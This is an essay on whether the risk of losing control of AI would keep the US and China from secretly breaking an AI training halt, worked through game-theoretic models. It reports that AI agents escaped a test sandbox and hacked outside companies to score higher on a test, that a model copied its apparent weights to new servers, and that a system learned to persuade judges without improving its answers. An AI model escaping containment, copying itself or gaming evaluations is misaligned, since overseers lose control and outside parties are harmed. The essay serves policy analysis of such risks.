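# Shared loss-of-control risk and the incentive to defect from an AI halt

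## Halts, defection and loss of control

An AI halt is an agreement between states to stop training more capable AI once a stated condition is met. Proposals usually focus on the United States and China, the two countries best placed to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In some proposals, the condition is that a model shows a dangerous ability. The abilities that would trigger the halt are also the ones a state would most want, so the temptation to break the agreement may be strongest just when it takes effect. A common reply is that an AI system dangerous enough to justify a halt also endangers the state that owns it, so a sensible government would leave it alone.

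Support for slowing AI down used to come mainly from academics and campaigners. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Halts and their triggers

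Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which government bodies would test any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. They would test the model at intervals during development, and if they judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure that work on it paused. This pause would apply only to the model that failed, whereas a full halt would stop everyone from training anything more capable.

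Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan (2026) describes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, is a halt of the fuller kind. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Meanwhile inspectors count chips and audit data centers. Not every proposal waits for a capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the scale of training from the outset, whatever the models can do. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks.)

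A trigger capability is an ability that brings the halt into force once an AI model has it. The idea grew out of company safety policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, discussed promises of the form "if a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place", with development delayed if the protections are not ready. His six candidates for X included advising a non-expert on making a biological or chemical weapon, greatly strengthening a state's cyber operations, and automating AI research.

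The most discussed trigger today is probably an AI system that can design and train its own successor. Such a system could start a cycle in which each generation builds a better one and people play a shrinking part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of its new code, though people still chose most of the problems. The worry is that small faults in what a model pursues could compound as models build their successors, until nobody understands the result well enough to correct it.

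Another typical trigger is a model's ability to copy itself to new machines and keep running when people try to shut it down. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not yet do this reliably, partly because they failed the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. It also described a laboratory case in which a model copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Such an escape falls short of self-replication, but it is one of the steps involved.

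Someone has to decide whether the trigger for a halt has been met, and this is difficult because testing for dangerous capabilities is an immature science, as Scholefield and her co-authors acknowledge. A model that can't complete a test task is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to do the dangerous task itself. A state that wants to continue development can therefore dispute whether a test result shows that the trigger has been met.

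### Defection

Defection means continuing the halted work, openly or in secret, while party to the halt. Anthropic, which favors having the option of a pause, concedes that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever continues while the others wait could take the lead. Training runs are also far easier to hide than missile silos.

That much is true of any pause, but a capability trigger makes the problem worse. Before the trigger, a secret training run produces a somewhat better model, and because the rival is training too, the advantage is small and may not last. After the trigger, the same run starts from a model that can, say, do AI research, so it speeds up every later run, while the rival, if it keeps its word, has stopped training. Both changes happen when the halt takes effect, which is why, according to the objection, the temptation to defect peaks then.

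The incentive to defect may not fade as a pause goes on. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that defects later can advance faster. In his illustrative numbers, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but under six months if it defects two years into the pause.

The table below presents the problem as a game in which two states, A and B, each choose whether to respect the halt. A payoff is a number for how much a state values an outcome, counting everything it cares about. The numbers here only rank the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and A's payoff comes first. A state's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other state does.

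| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by holding back. Promises do not help, because each side would rather break them. Mutual restraint requires a change in the payoffs, such as inspections backed by a penalty large enough to make defecting unattractive.

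*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a game of this type. It measures a state's security as the state's own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By that measure, slowing down alone always makes a state less secure. But the formula has no term for harm that a state might suffer from its own AI, and the reply to the objection starts from this omission.

### Loss of control and its neighbors

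Here, loss of control means AI systems acting against their owner's wishes in ways the owner cannot stop or reverse. Published definitions tend to be broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people passively hand control over. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The narrower sense suits the question of whether a state has reason to fear a system it built and meant to use.

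Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. According to the Singapore document, the evidence so far concerns particular abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, and does not show that current systems could cause one.

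One cause of loss of control is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend. It can arise during training. In one experiment that the safety report describes, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that their answers were right, but did not improve the answers. In another, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither system escaped human control, which would also require the ability to get around its overseers and access to something that matters. Loss of control could also occur without misalignment, if a person deliberately set an AI system on a course that nobody could later stop.

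Misuse is distinct from loss of control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), uses the word only for cases in which a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, such as a hacker who gets its help to attack a power station. The paper also treats mistakes separately, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The safety report draws the boundary differently and lists loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside reliability problems, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

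The distinction between loss of control, misuse and ordinary faults matters a good deal for whether a state would defect from a halt. A state that builds an AI system to attack others expects them to bear the damage, so the danger of misuse may be why it wants the system. An ordinary fault harms the owner, but the owner can switch the system off and repair it. An owner that loses control of the system can't do this, and may be the first to suffer.

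### The reply

A capability dangerous enough to trigger a halt also endangers the state that holds it, because uncontrollable AI may do as much harm to its owner as to a rival. A state that takes this danger seriously expects to gain less from defecting. If it expects to gain little enough, its best response to a rival that observes the halt is to observe it too.

If that is right, the game changes. Successful cheating drops below mutual restraint in each state's ranking, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt:

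| Trust dilemma | B restrains itself | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these payoffs, A does better to restrain itself if B does (4 against 3) and to defect if B defects (2 against 1). Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because in either case neither side gains by changing course on its own. A state that wants to keep the halt will still break it if it expects the other to, so inspections matter mainly because they give each side reason to believe the other is complying.

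Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the reply as a criticism of the case for racing on its own terms. That case assumes that superintelligence could overwhelm the armed forces of a great power. Out of control, the same system could overwhelm the armed forces of the country that built it. They add that so decisive an advantage would require extremely rapid progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the thing. (They also fear a war to stop the project, and a dangerous concentration of power at home, but those are separate arguments.)

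Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call loss of control a "public cost", borne by developer and rival alike, and allow for it to exceed the value of winning. When the cost is high enough, a pause is each state's best choice in their model, although they think the room for one is limited at present. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts AI with older weapons such as missiles and nuclear warheads, which mainly damage the enemy and endanger their owner through the enemy's response. Nuclear winter complicates this contrast, because soot from burning cities could cause severe cooling that harms the attacker too.

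Others think racing remains rational. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage" (quoted by Katzke and Futerman). Roussel and colleagues cite him for the view that each state has an incentive to continue even if both would be better off stopping. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned in October 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He cited a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. As Roussel and colleagues present it, his warning concerns a pause by one side. It is an argument against a mutual halt only if one also assumes that China would join and then cheat, or would never join.

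Katzke and Futerman, who make this reply, grant that fear of losing control of its own AI may not be enough to keep a state from defecting. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If that government considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will build the superintelligence, since 10% is the smaller risk.

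All this assumes that the trigger capabilities would be worth a great deal to a military, which is open to dispute. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage would require a leap that is too fast for rivals to follow and that undermines nuclear deterrence. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up. Leonard Dung, a co-author of the Roussel paper, has also challenged the assumption in separate work with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum. High military value is assumed for the sake of argument, because if the value were low, there would be little temptation to defect and no need for a reply.

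## The reply set out as an argument

Written out in full, the reply has four premises:

1. A state that defects with a trigger capability runs a real chance of loss of control.
2. If that happens, the state itself suffers, along with everyone else.
3. The state's leaders believe this.
4. In their eyes, the loss they can expect outweighs the gain they can expect.

It follows that the state does better to keep the halt than to break it, so long as its rival keeps it too.

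The chance in premise 1 covers everything the defector goes on to do. A model that has just triggered a halt may be harmless while it stays on its servers, and the danger comes from using it to train stronger models. The chance depends on the capability and on how carefully the defector proceeds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on computer chips that could prove how their owners use them, points out that a defector far enough ahead could give up part of its lead to make the work safer.

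Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts illustrated premise 2 in a 2023 article for Time by comparing AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but if one person sprints, the ice may break under the whole crowd, including the sprinter. The comparison fits only if the AI system is strong enough to overwhelm its owner. A state that wants AI mainly for economic growth might gain a great deal from a system that could never do that.

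Premise 3 is there because, as Roussel and colleagues note, states act on the danger they perceive. A mistaken fear of losing control would restrain a state as effectively as a justified one, and a real danger that no leader believed in would not restrain anyone. Whether the danger is real probably matters most for how long the fear lasts. The fear may fade during the halt if years pass without an accident, or if a government's own scientists report that they have solved the problem.

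Premise 4 compares two amounts, and most of the difficulty lies there.

### A smaller gain or a net loss

This reply has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the risk of losing control makes defection less attractive than it looks. The strong version is that the risk makes defection worse than keeping the halt, even for a state that cares only about itself.

Suppose a state values winning the race safely at 1 and a halt that both sides keep at 0. It thinks defecting carries a 10% chance of loss of control, which it values at −5. The expected value of defecting is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its chance, or 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. The risk lowers the value of defecting from 1 to 0.4, so the weak reply is correct. But 0.4 is still more than 0, so the state defects. If the state values loss of control at −20 instead, the expected value of defecting is 0.9 ×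 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. This is less than 0, so the strong reply is correct too.

The offset is how much a state's own expected loss from loss of control reduces its expected gain from defecting. The offset is 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, and the expected gain is 0.9 in both. The weak reply requires only that the offset be above zero, while the strong reply requires it to be larger than the gain.

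Even the weak reply has some practical value, because it lowers the penalty needed to deter a state from defecting. If inspectors had an even chance of catching a defector, the penalty would have to be more than 2 to deter a state that saw no risk in defecting. With the 10% risk and a loss of 5, a penalty above 0.8 would be enough.

Advocates of restraint tend to make the strong reply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, conclude that racing "is not in anyone's self-interest". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do.) They argue this partly by doubting that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, so their conclusion is harder to reach for someone who grants that the prize is large. Katzke and Futerman grant that the prize is large, but still hold that no state would have reason to build superintelligence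 if it had even limited trust that the others were not building it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, is more guarded, writing that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

### If the rival has halted

A little algebra shows how large the risk has to be for the strong reply to work. Let G be a state's gain from winning safely and L its own loss from loss of control, both measured against a mutual halt valued at 0. Let p be the chance of loss of control if the state defects alone. Assume for now that a lone defector that keeps control is certain to win. It then gets G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so defection pays when

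(1 − p)G > pL.

The two sides are equal when p = G/(G + L), which is the break-even risk. The state does better by defecting than by keeping the halt only when the risk is below this level. If losing control is as bad as winning is good (L = G), the break-even risk is 50%. If losing control is ten times as bad, the break-even risk is about 9.1%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, about 1%.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same rule to answer a commentator who thought an agreement would need a chance of doom "well north of 50%". By this rule, a state needs to see a risk that high only if it thinks losing control is no worse than winning is good. The post also notes that the break-even risk doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. Much of the case for racing rests on fear of the other side, but a state can't lose the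 race to a rival that has really halted.

The rule exposes a gap in Katzke and Futerman's argument. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and hold that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home is enough for both powers to prefer restraint. A 1% chance of loss of control is hardly negligible, but on its own it deters a state only if the state thinks losing control is at least 99 times as bad as winning is good. A government might well think so if it expects loss of control to cause extinction, but probably won't if it expects something more like a very costly industrial disaster.

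There is no agreed way to compare the harm of losing control with the benefit of winning, and plausible assumptions give very different answers. Aarne and Petrie value continued cooperation at 1, catastrophe at 0 and winning at 1.5. On that scale L is only twice G, so a state that was sure of winning would accept any risk below one in three. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. They estimate that a state that valued territory and resources in simple proportion to their amount might put winning at between 2 and 10. At 10, it would accept any risk below 90%.

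The economist Charles Jones found a similar sensitivity in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which weighs the growth AI might bring against the risk of extinction for society as a whole and does not include a rival. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, without limit, large enough gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling as income grows, the acceptable risk is far smaller. States that mainly want to keep what they have should therefore be easier to deter than states that want to dominate.

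Decision-makers may also have personal reasons to defect. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that a leader might expect superintelligence to let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would make G enormous for that person. The post's author replied that most government decision-makers are not thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

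So far the defector has been certain to win if it keeps control. In practice, the rival may discover the cheating and start racing too. Aarne and Petrie allow for this and find that, with a 10% risk of catastrophe and winning valued at 1.5, defection is not worthwhile unless the defector has at least a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection therefore strengthens the reply, because a defector caught early is less likely to win. Suppose winning safely is worth 1, losing to the rival is worth -1, and the risk of losing control is 10%. A defector sure to beat its rival is deterred only if L is above 9. If it has only a 75% chance of beating its rival, an L above 4.5 is enough.

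### If the rival is racing

A state that expects its rival to race faces a different choice, because holding back no longer keeps it safe. The rival may win, or may lose control of its own AI and take everyone down with it. Four more quantities are needed:

- D is the state's loss if the rival wins safely.
- q is the chance of loss of control if the rival races alone.
- r is the chance of loss of control if both race.
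- w is the state's chance of winning if both race and control is kept.

If the state holds back, it loses D with probability 1 − q and L with probability q. Its expected payoff is

−(1 − q)D − qL.

If it joins the race, there is a chance r that it loses L. Otherwise it wins G with probability w and loses D with probability 1 − w. Its expected payoff is

(1 − r)[wG − (1 − w)D] − rL.

Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms shows that joining pays when

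(1 − r)w(G + D) > (r − q)(L − D).

The left side is the state's chance of winning safely, multiplied by how much better winning is than defeat. The right side is the offset for a state that joins, which is the added risk, r − q, multiplied by how much worse loss of control is than defeat. It uses r − q instead of the full risk r because a state that stays out is already exposed to q.

Roussel and colleagues make the same division in their model, with one threshold for a rival that pauses and another for a rival that races. The two thresholds can differ greatly, so a state may have good reason never to defect first and equally good reason to join a race once it has begun.

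#### When joining adds no risk

If r equals q, the right-hand side is zero. The state is then better off joining, however large L is, provided it has some chance of winning safely, because the catastrophe is just as likely whether or not it takes part.

The cost of ruin appears in the payoffs of both the country that deploys first and the one that waits, so it drops out of the comparison between them. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect" and concludes that a bigger catastrophe does nothing to slow a race. That follows for a race already under way, in which somebody is going to deploy, but not for two states that have both halted, since each can still avoid the risk by leaving things as they are.

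In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also assume that one country speeding up is enough to create the full shared risk. In their model, each country speeds up if it expects the other to. They acknowledge that this result could change if a second country speeding up made catastrophe more likely.

The LessWrong post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. In that case only the winner's AI matters, so a second racer adds no risk if both are equally careful. But if the loser's AI can also escape, and each AI carries an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one loss of control is 19%. In the comments, the post's author accepts that halting can be the only stable outcome if both AIs can escape and the risk is high enough. A second racer may also add risk if competition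 leads both sides to skip safety work.

Joining the race can even appear to reduce the risk. Suppose a state thinks its own project has a 10% chance of losing control and its rival's has 20%, that only the winner's AI matters, and that each side is equally likely to win. The risk is 20% if the state stays out and 15% if it joins. Fear of losing control then gives the state a reason to race, and that reason grows stronger the more it fears this outcome. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". Both sides can believe they are the more careful one, so the premium may push them into a race that is more dangerous than either expects.

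#### When defeat is as bad as losing control

The right-hand side is also zero if D equals L. If a state considers a safe victory by its rival as bad as loss of control, the shared risk gives it no reason to stay out of the race once its rival is racing. Some security thinkers place D close to L.

Katzke and Futerman's example of an American government weighing a 10% risk of losing control against a 20% chance of a Chinese superintelligence depends on the same assumption. Suppose instead that Chinese dominance is less bad than loss of control, that China has the same 10% chance of losing control, and that winning has no value in itself. The government then does better to hold back if Chinese dominance is less than about 44% as bad as loss of control.

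The example is a problem for the strong reply. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival above everything else, which makes L very large compared with G. But the same assumption makes being at the mercy of an enemy a worst case too, so D is also very large. Such a state has strong reason to keep a halt if its rival is keeping it, and to race if its rival is racing.

Aarne and Petrie likewise set defeat equal to catastrophe in their calculation, but they call this unrealistic because states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. They add that defection could be more tempting if states saw defeat as less bad than catastrophe. They are considering a state that breaks a working agreement and may lose the race it starts, so fear of defeat discourages it from defecting. If a rival has already defected, the same fear pushes the state to join the race.

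### A worked example

Take two identical states. Each values a safe win at 1 and considers a safe win by its rival a loss of 1, so G = D = 1. The chance of loss of control is 10% if either races alone (p = q = 0.10) and 15% if both do (r = 0.15). If both race and control is kept, each has an even chance of winning (w = 0.5). These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. With L = 10, one state's expected payoffs are:

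| L = 10 | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state halts | 0 | −1.9 |
| This state races | −0.1 | −1.5 |

If both halt, the payoff is 0 by definition. A state that races alone gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. A state that halts while its rival races gets −0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −1.9. If both race, a safe win and a safe loss are equally likely and cancel out, leaving −0.15 × 10 = −1.5.

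This is a trust dilemma. Halting is slightly better if the rival halts (0 against −0.1), but racing is better if the rival races (−1.5 against −1.9).

A state gains by defecting from a mutual halt when 0.9 > 0.1L, or L < 9. It gains by joining a race when 0.85 > 0.05(L − 1), or L < 18. So if L is below 9, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each state races whatever the other does. If L is between 9 and 18, the game is a trust dilemma, and each state does best to halt if the other halts and race if the other races. If L is above 18, each state does best to halt whatever the other does.

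Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern of three zones in a more elaborate model of two competing companies. In their model, only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk.

In the middle zone, a halt survives only if each side trusts the other enough. At L = 10, a state that keeps the halt gains 0.1 if its rival is honest and loses 0.4 if the rival is cheating. It therefore needs to be more than 80% sure that the rival is honest. That threshold falls to 50% at L = 12 and 20% at L = 15. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain a halt, because racing is so dangerous that little trust is required. In this example, that is true near the top of the zone, but just above L = 9 the state needs to be almost certain that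 its rival is honest.

The required trust changes greatly if defeat is as bad as loss of control (D = L). With the other numbers unchanged and L = 10, a state would have to be about 98% sure that its rival would keep to the halt. Making loss of control worse lowers this figure a little at first, but never below about 81%, because defeat gets worse by the same amount.

Added risk matters just as much. The next table returns to D = 1 and varies only the chance of loss of control when both states race.

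| Chance of loss of control if both race | Added risk | Halting is best whatever the rival does if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | no value of L |
| 11% | 1 point | 90 |
| 15% | 5 points | 18 |
| 19% | 9 points | 10 |

The lower boundary stays at 9 because it depends only on what happens when one state defects alone. If the risk when both race is 19%, as it would be for two independent projects, the trust dilemma almost disappears. A state with an L of 11 would then halt even if it expected its rival to race. If the second project added no risk, a state that expected its rival to race would not halt, however bad the catastrophe.

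### Harm to other countries

In these calculations, a danger shared by the whole world deters a state no more than a danger to that state alone. L is the state's own loss, so the offset is the same whether runaway AI would ruin only that state or every country. The danger deters the state because the state itself would be a victim. The number of other victims matters only if the state cares about them or depends on them.

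If L is 5 in the worked example, a state that defects alone can expect to gain 0.4, while its rival, which kept to the halt, can expect to lose 1.4. Together they can expect to lose 1, and every other country faces a 10% chance of disaster with no chance of gaining anything. With the example's other numbers unchanged, defection makes the two states worse off in total at any positive L, but the defector can expect to gain as long as L is below 9. So a halt may be well worth having for the world even when a member would gain by breaking it.

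Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that each company counts only its own lost profits, and note that counting harm to society would make restraint easier. In Tan's two-player race, the total loss from ruin is twice what either player counts, so even a player that fully accounts for its own loss moves too early.

A state that judges itself against its rival may give the danger even less weight, since a disaster that ruins both leaves neither ahead. Sharing the risk would make the offset smaller for such a state.

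Tan proposes holding whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage, up to twice the loss each player counts. Tan concedes that nobody could enforce the penalty after an existential disaster, but believes the threat would still deter unsafe deployment beforehand. That is hard to accept for the worst outcomes, because a state that expects no court to survive has little reason to fear being sued. Liability looks more useful for smaller accidents, where the culprit and someone to collect damages would both survive.

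## What formal models of an AI race find

The calculations so far took the chance of losing control as given. In a real race, it would depend on how much each side neglected safety, which would depend on how close the rival was and how much each side minded losing the race. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built models of this. Their conclusions differ on whether self-interest could keep states in a halt, mostly because the models give the states different choices.

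### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster hits everyone. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.8 therefore gains 0.2 in the race and, if it wins, accepts a 20% chance of disaster.

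Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own level. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when the largest possible gap in capability equals the speed a team gains by dropping every precaution.

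| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer because a team has less to gain by beating its rivals. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner among many teams is then likely to be a very capable one that had little need to cut corners.

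Less intuitively, a team has little reason to take risks if it has no idea where it stands, but a strong reason if it knows a rival is just behind. This is a problem for a halt, because the inspections that verify it could also show each government how close its rival is. If the halt then collapsed, that knowledge might make the race that followed worse.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify that result. In their model, the state with the higher score can still lose, because research involves luck. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 2 and 73% of the time if it is 10. Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because a little extra speed then makes a state much more likely to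 win.

In the main simulation, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, so even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and a state that learns it is far behind has less reason to take chances.

They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, the US Air Force concluded that America was far behind, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example fits the model only loosely, because the disaster in the model comes from building the technology, whereas the main fear about missiles was that somebody would fire them.

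Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of those it takes. At maximum enmity, if neither knows its capability, giving the loser's safety as much weight as the winner's can halve the level of safety both choose. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a state has more reason to stay out of a race if a second project adds risk, because that finding is about whether to race, not how carefully. A danger from the loser's AI could discourage a state from entering and still make it more careless once it was in.

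Neither model gives states the option of staying out of the race, so the models can show how dangerous a race becomes once it has begun, but not whether anyone would leave a halt to start one.

### Restraint as an option

Katzke and Futerman do let states decline to build superintelligence. They give the choice these payoffs:

| | B restrains itself | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
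| A builds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(In their printed table the 0 and the 2 are the other way round. Read in the usual order, it would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts their text.)

Katzke and Futerman's game is a trust dilemma, and an easy one to escape. A state does better to hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will too, so they think inspections could be far from perfect and still suffice. But the 11% depends on the payoff of 10 they assign to mutual restraint, which they don't derive from anything. If mutual restraint were worth 3, a state would need to be more than 50% sure, and at 2.1 it would need to be about 91% sure. Below 2 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman defend the order of the payoffs by arguing that a race risks war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

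An objection is that some of these losses fall more on citizens than on the state. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. That would be terrible for citizens, but it would not necessarily weaken the state against other states, and the officials who decide whether to defect may expect to be the ones in control. If this danger doesn't count as a loss to the state, fear of war and loss of control would have to be enough to make building alone worth less than restraint.

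Defeat may also look worse to a state than to its citizens. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman quote him, but concede that a state concerned only with its own survival might choose differently. People can live through the conquest of their country, so for them defeat is less bad than extinction (D is smaller than L). A state that conquest would abolish may consider the two equally bad, and then the shared risk gives it no reason to stay out of a race that its rival has begun. This probably applies less to governments that answer to voters, because they have some reason to count their citizens' losses as their own.

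### Four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues derive payoffs from explicit assumptions about the odds. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and four quantities describe their situation:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start over the laggard. At parity it is 0.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. (It has nothing to do with w, the chance of winning used earlier.)
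- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. At C = 5, it is as bad as five safe wins would be good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is the role of luck. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

Roussel and his co-authors describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas, one of the two states always builds it, and σ only affects which one does.

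In the model, catastrophe has a 15% chance of occurring if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins. Racing is also faster, so when two states are equal and σ = 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time.

They name the four possible patterns after the outcomes that are stable:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
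- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, as in any trust dilemma.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- In Preemption, both race. The prisoner's dilemma is one case of this.

At parity, a state does better to pause beside a pausing rival when

C > (W/0.3)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1,

and beside a racing rival when

C > (0.85W/0.3)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1.

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. The thresholds for three sets of assumptions are:

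| Assumptions | Pauses beside a pausing rival if C is above | Pauses beside a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, two equal states both race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses regardless of what the other does. The 1.6 threshold is low, and anyone who expects loss of control to mean extinction would presumably put C far higher. More luck or a smaller prize lowers both thresholds.

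The threshold is much higher when the rival is racing because joining the race then adds little risk. If only the rival races, the chance of catastrophe is 12.3% (the rival wins 82% of the time, and 15% of those wins end in catastrophe). If both race, the chance is 15%, only 2.7 percentage points higher. Joining also raises the state's chance of winning from 18% to 50%.

Inequality between the states can break a pause that would hold between equals. Suppose the leader's head start is 0.2, which at σ = 0.1 gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing. With W = 1 and C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. That range includes C = 2, where a pause between equals can last.

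A different model, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, gives a more hopeful picture of laggards. In it, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes enforce itself, because both sides do better by keeping it.

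In the companion essay to the Roussel paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven interprets current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

### What a pause means

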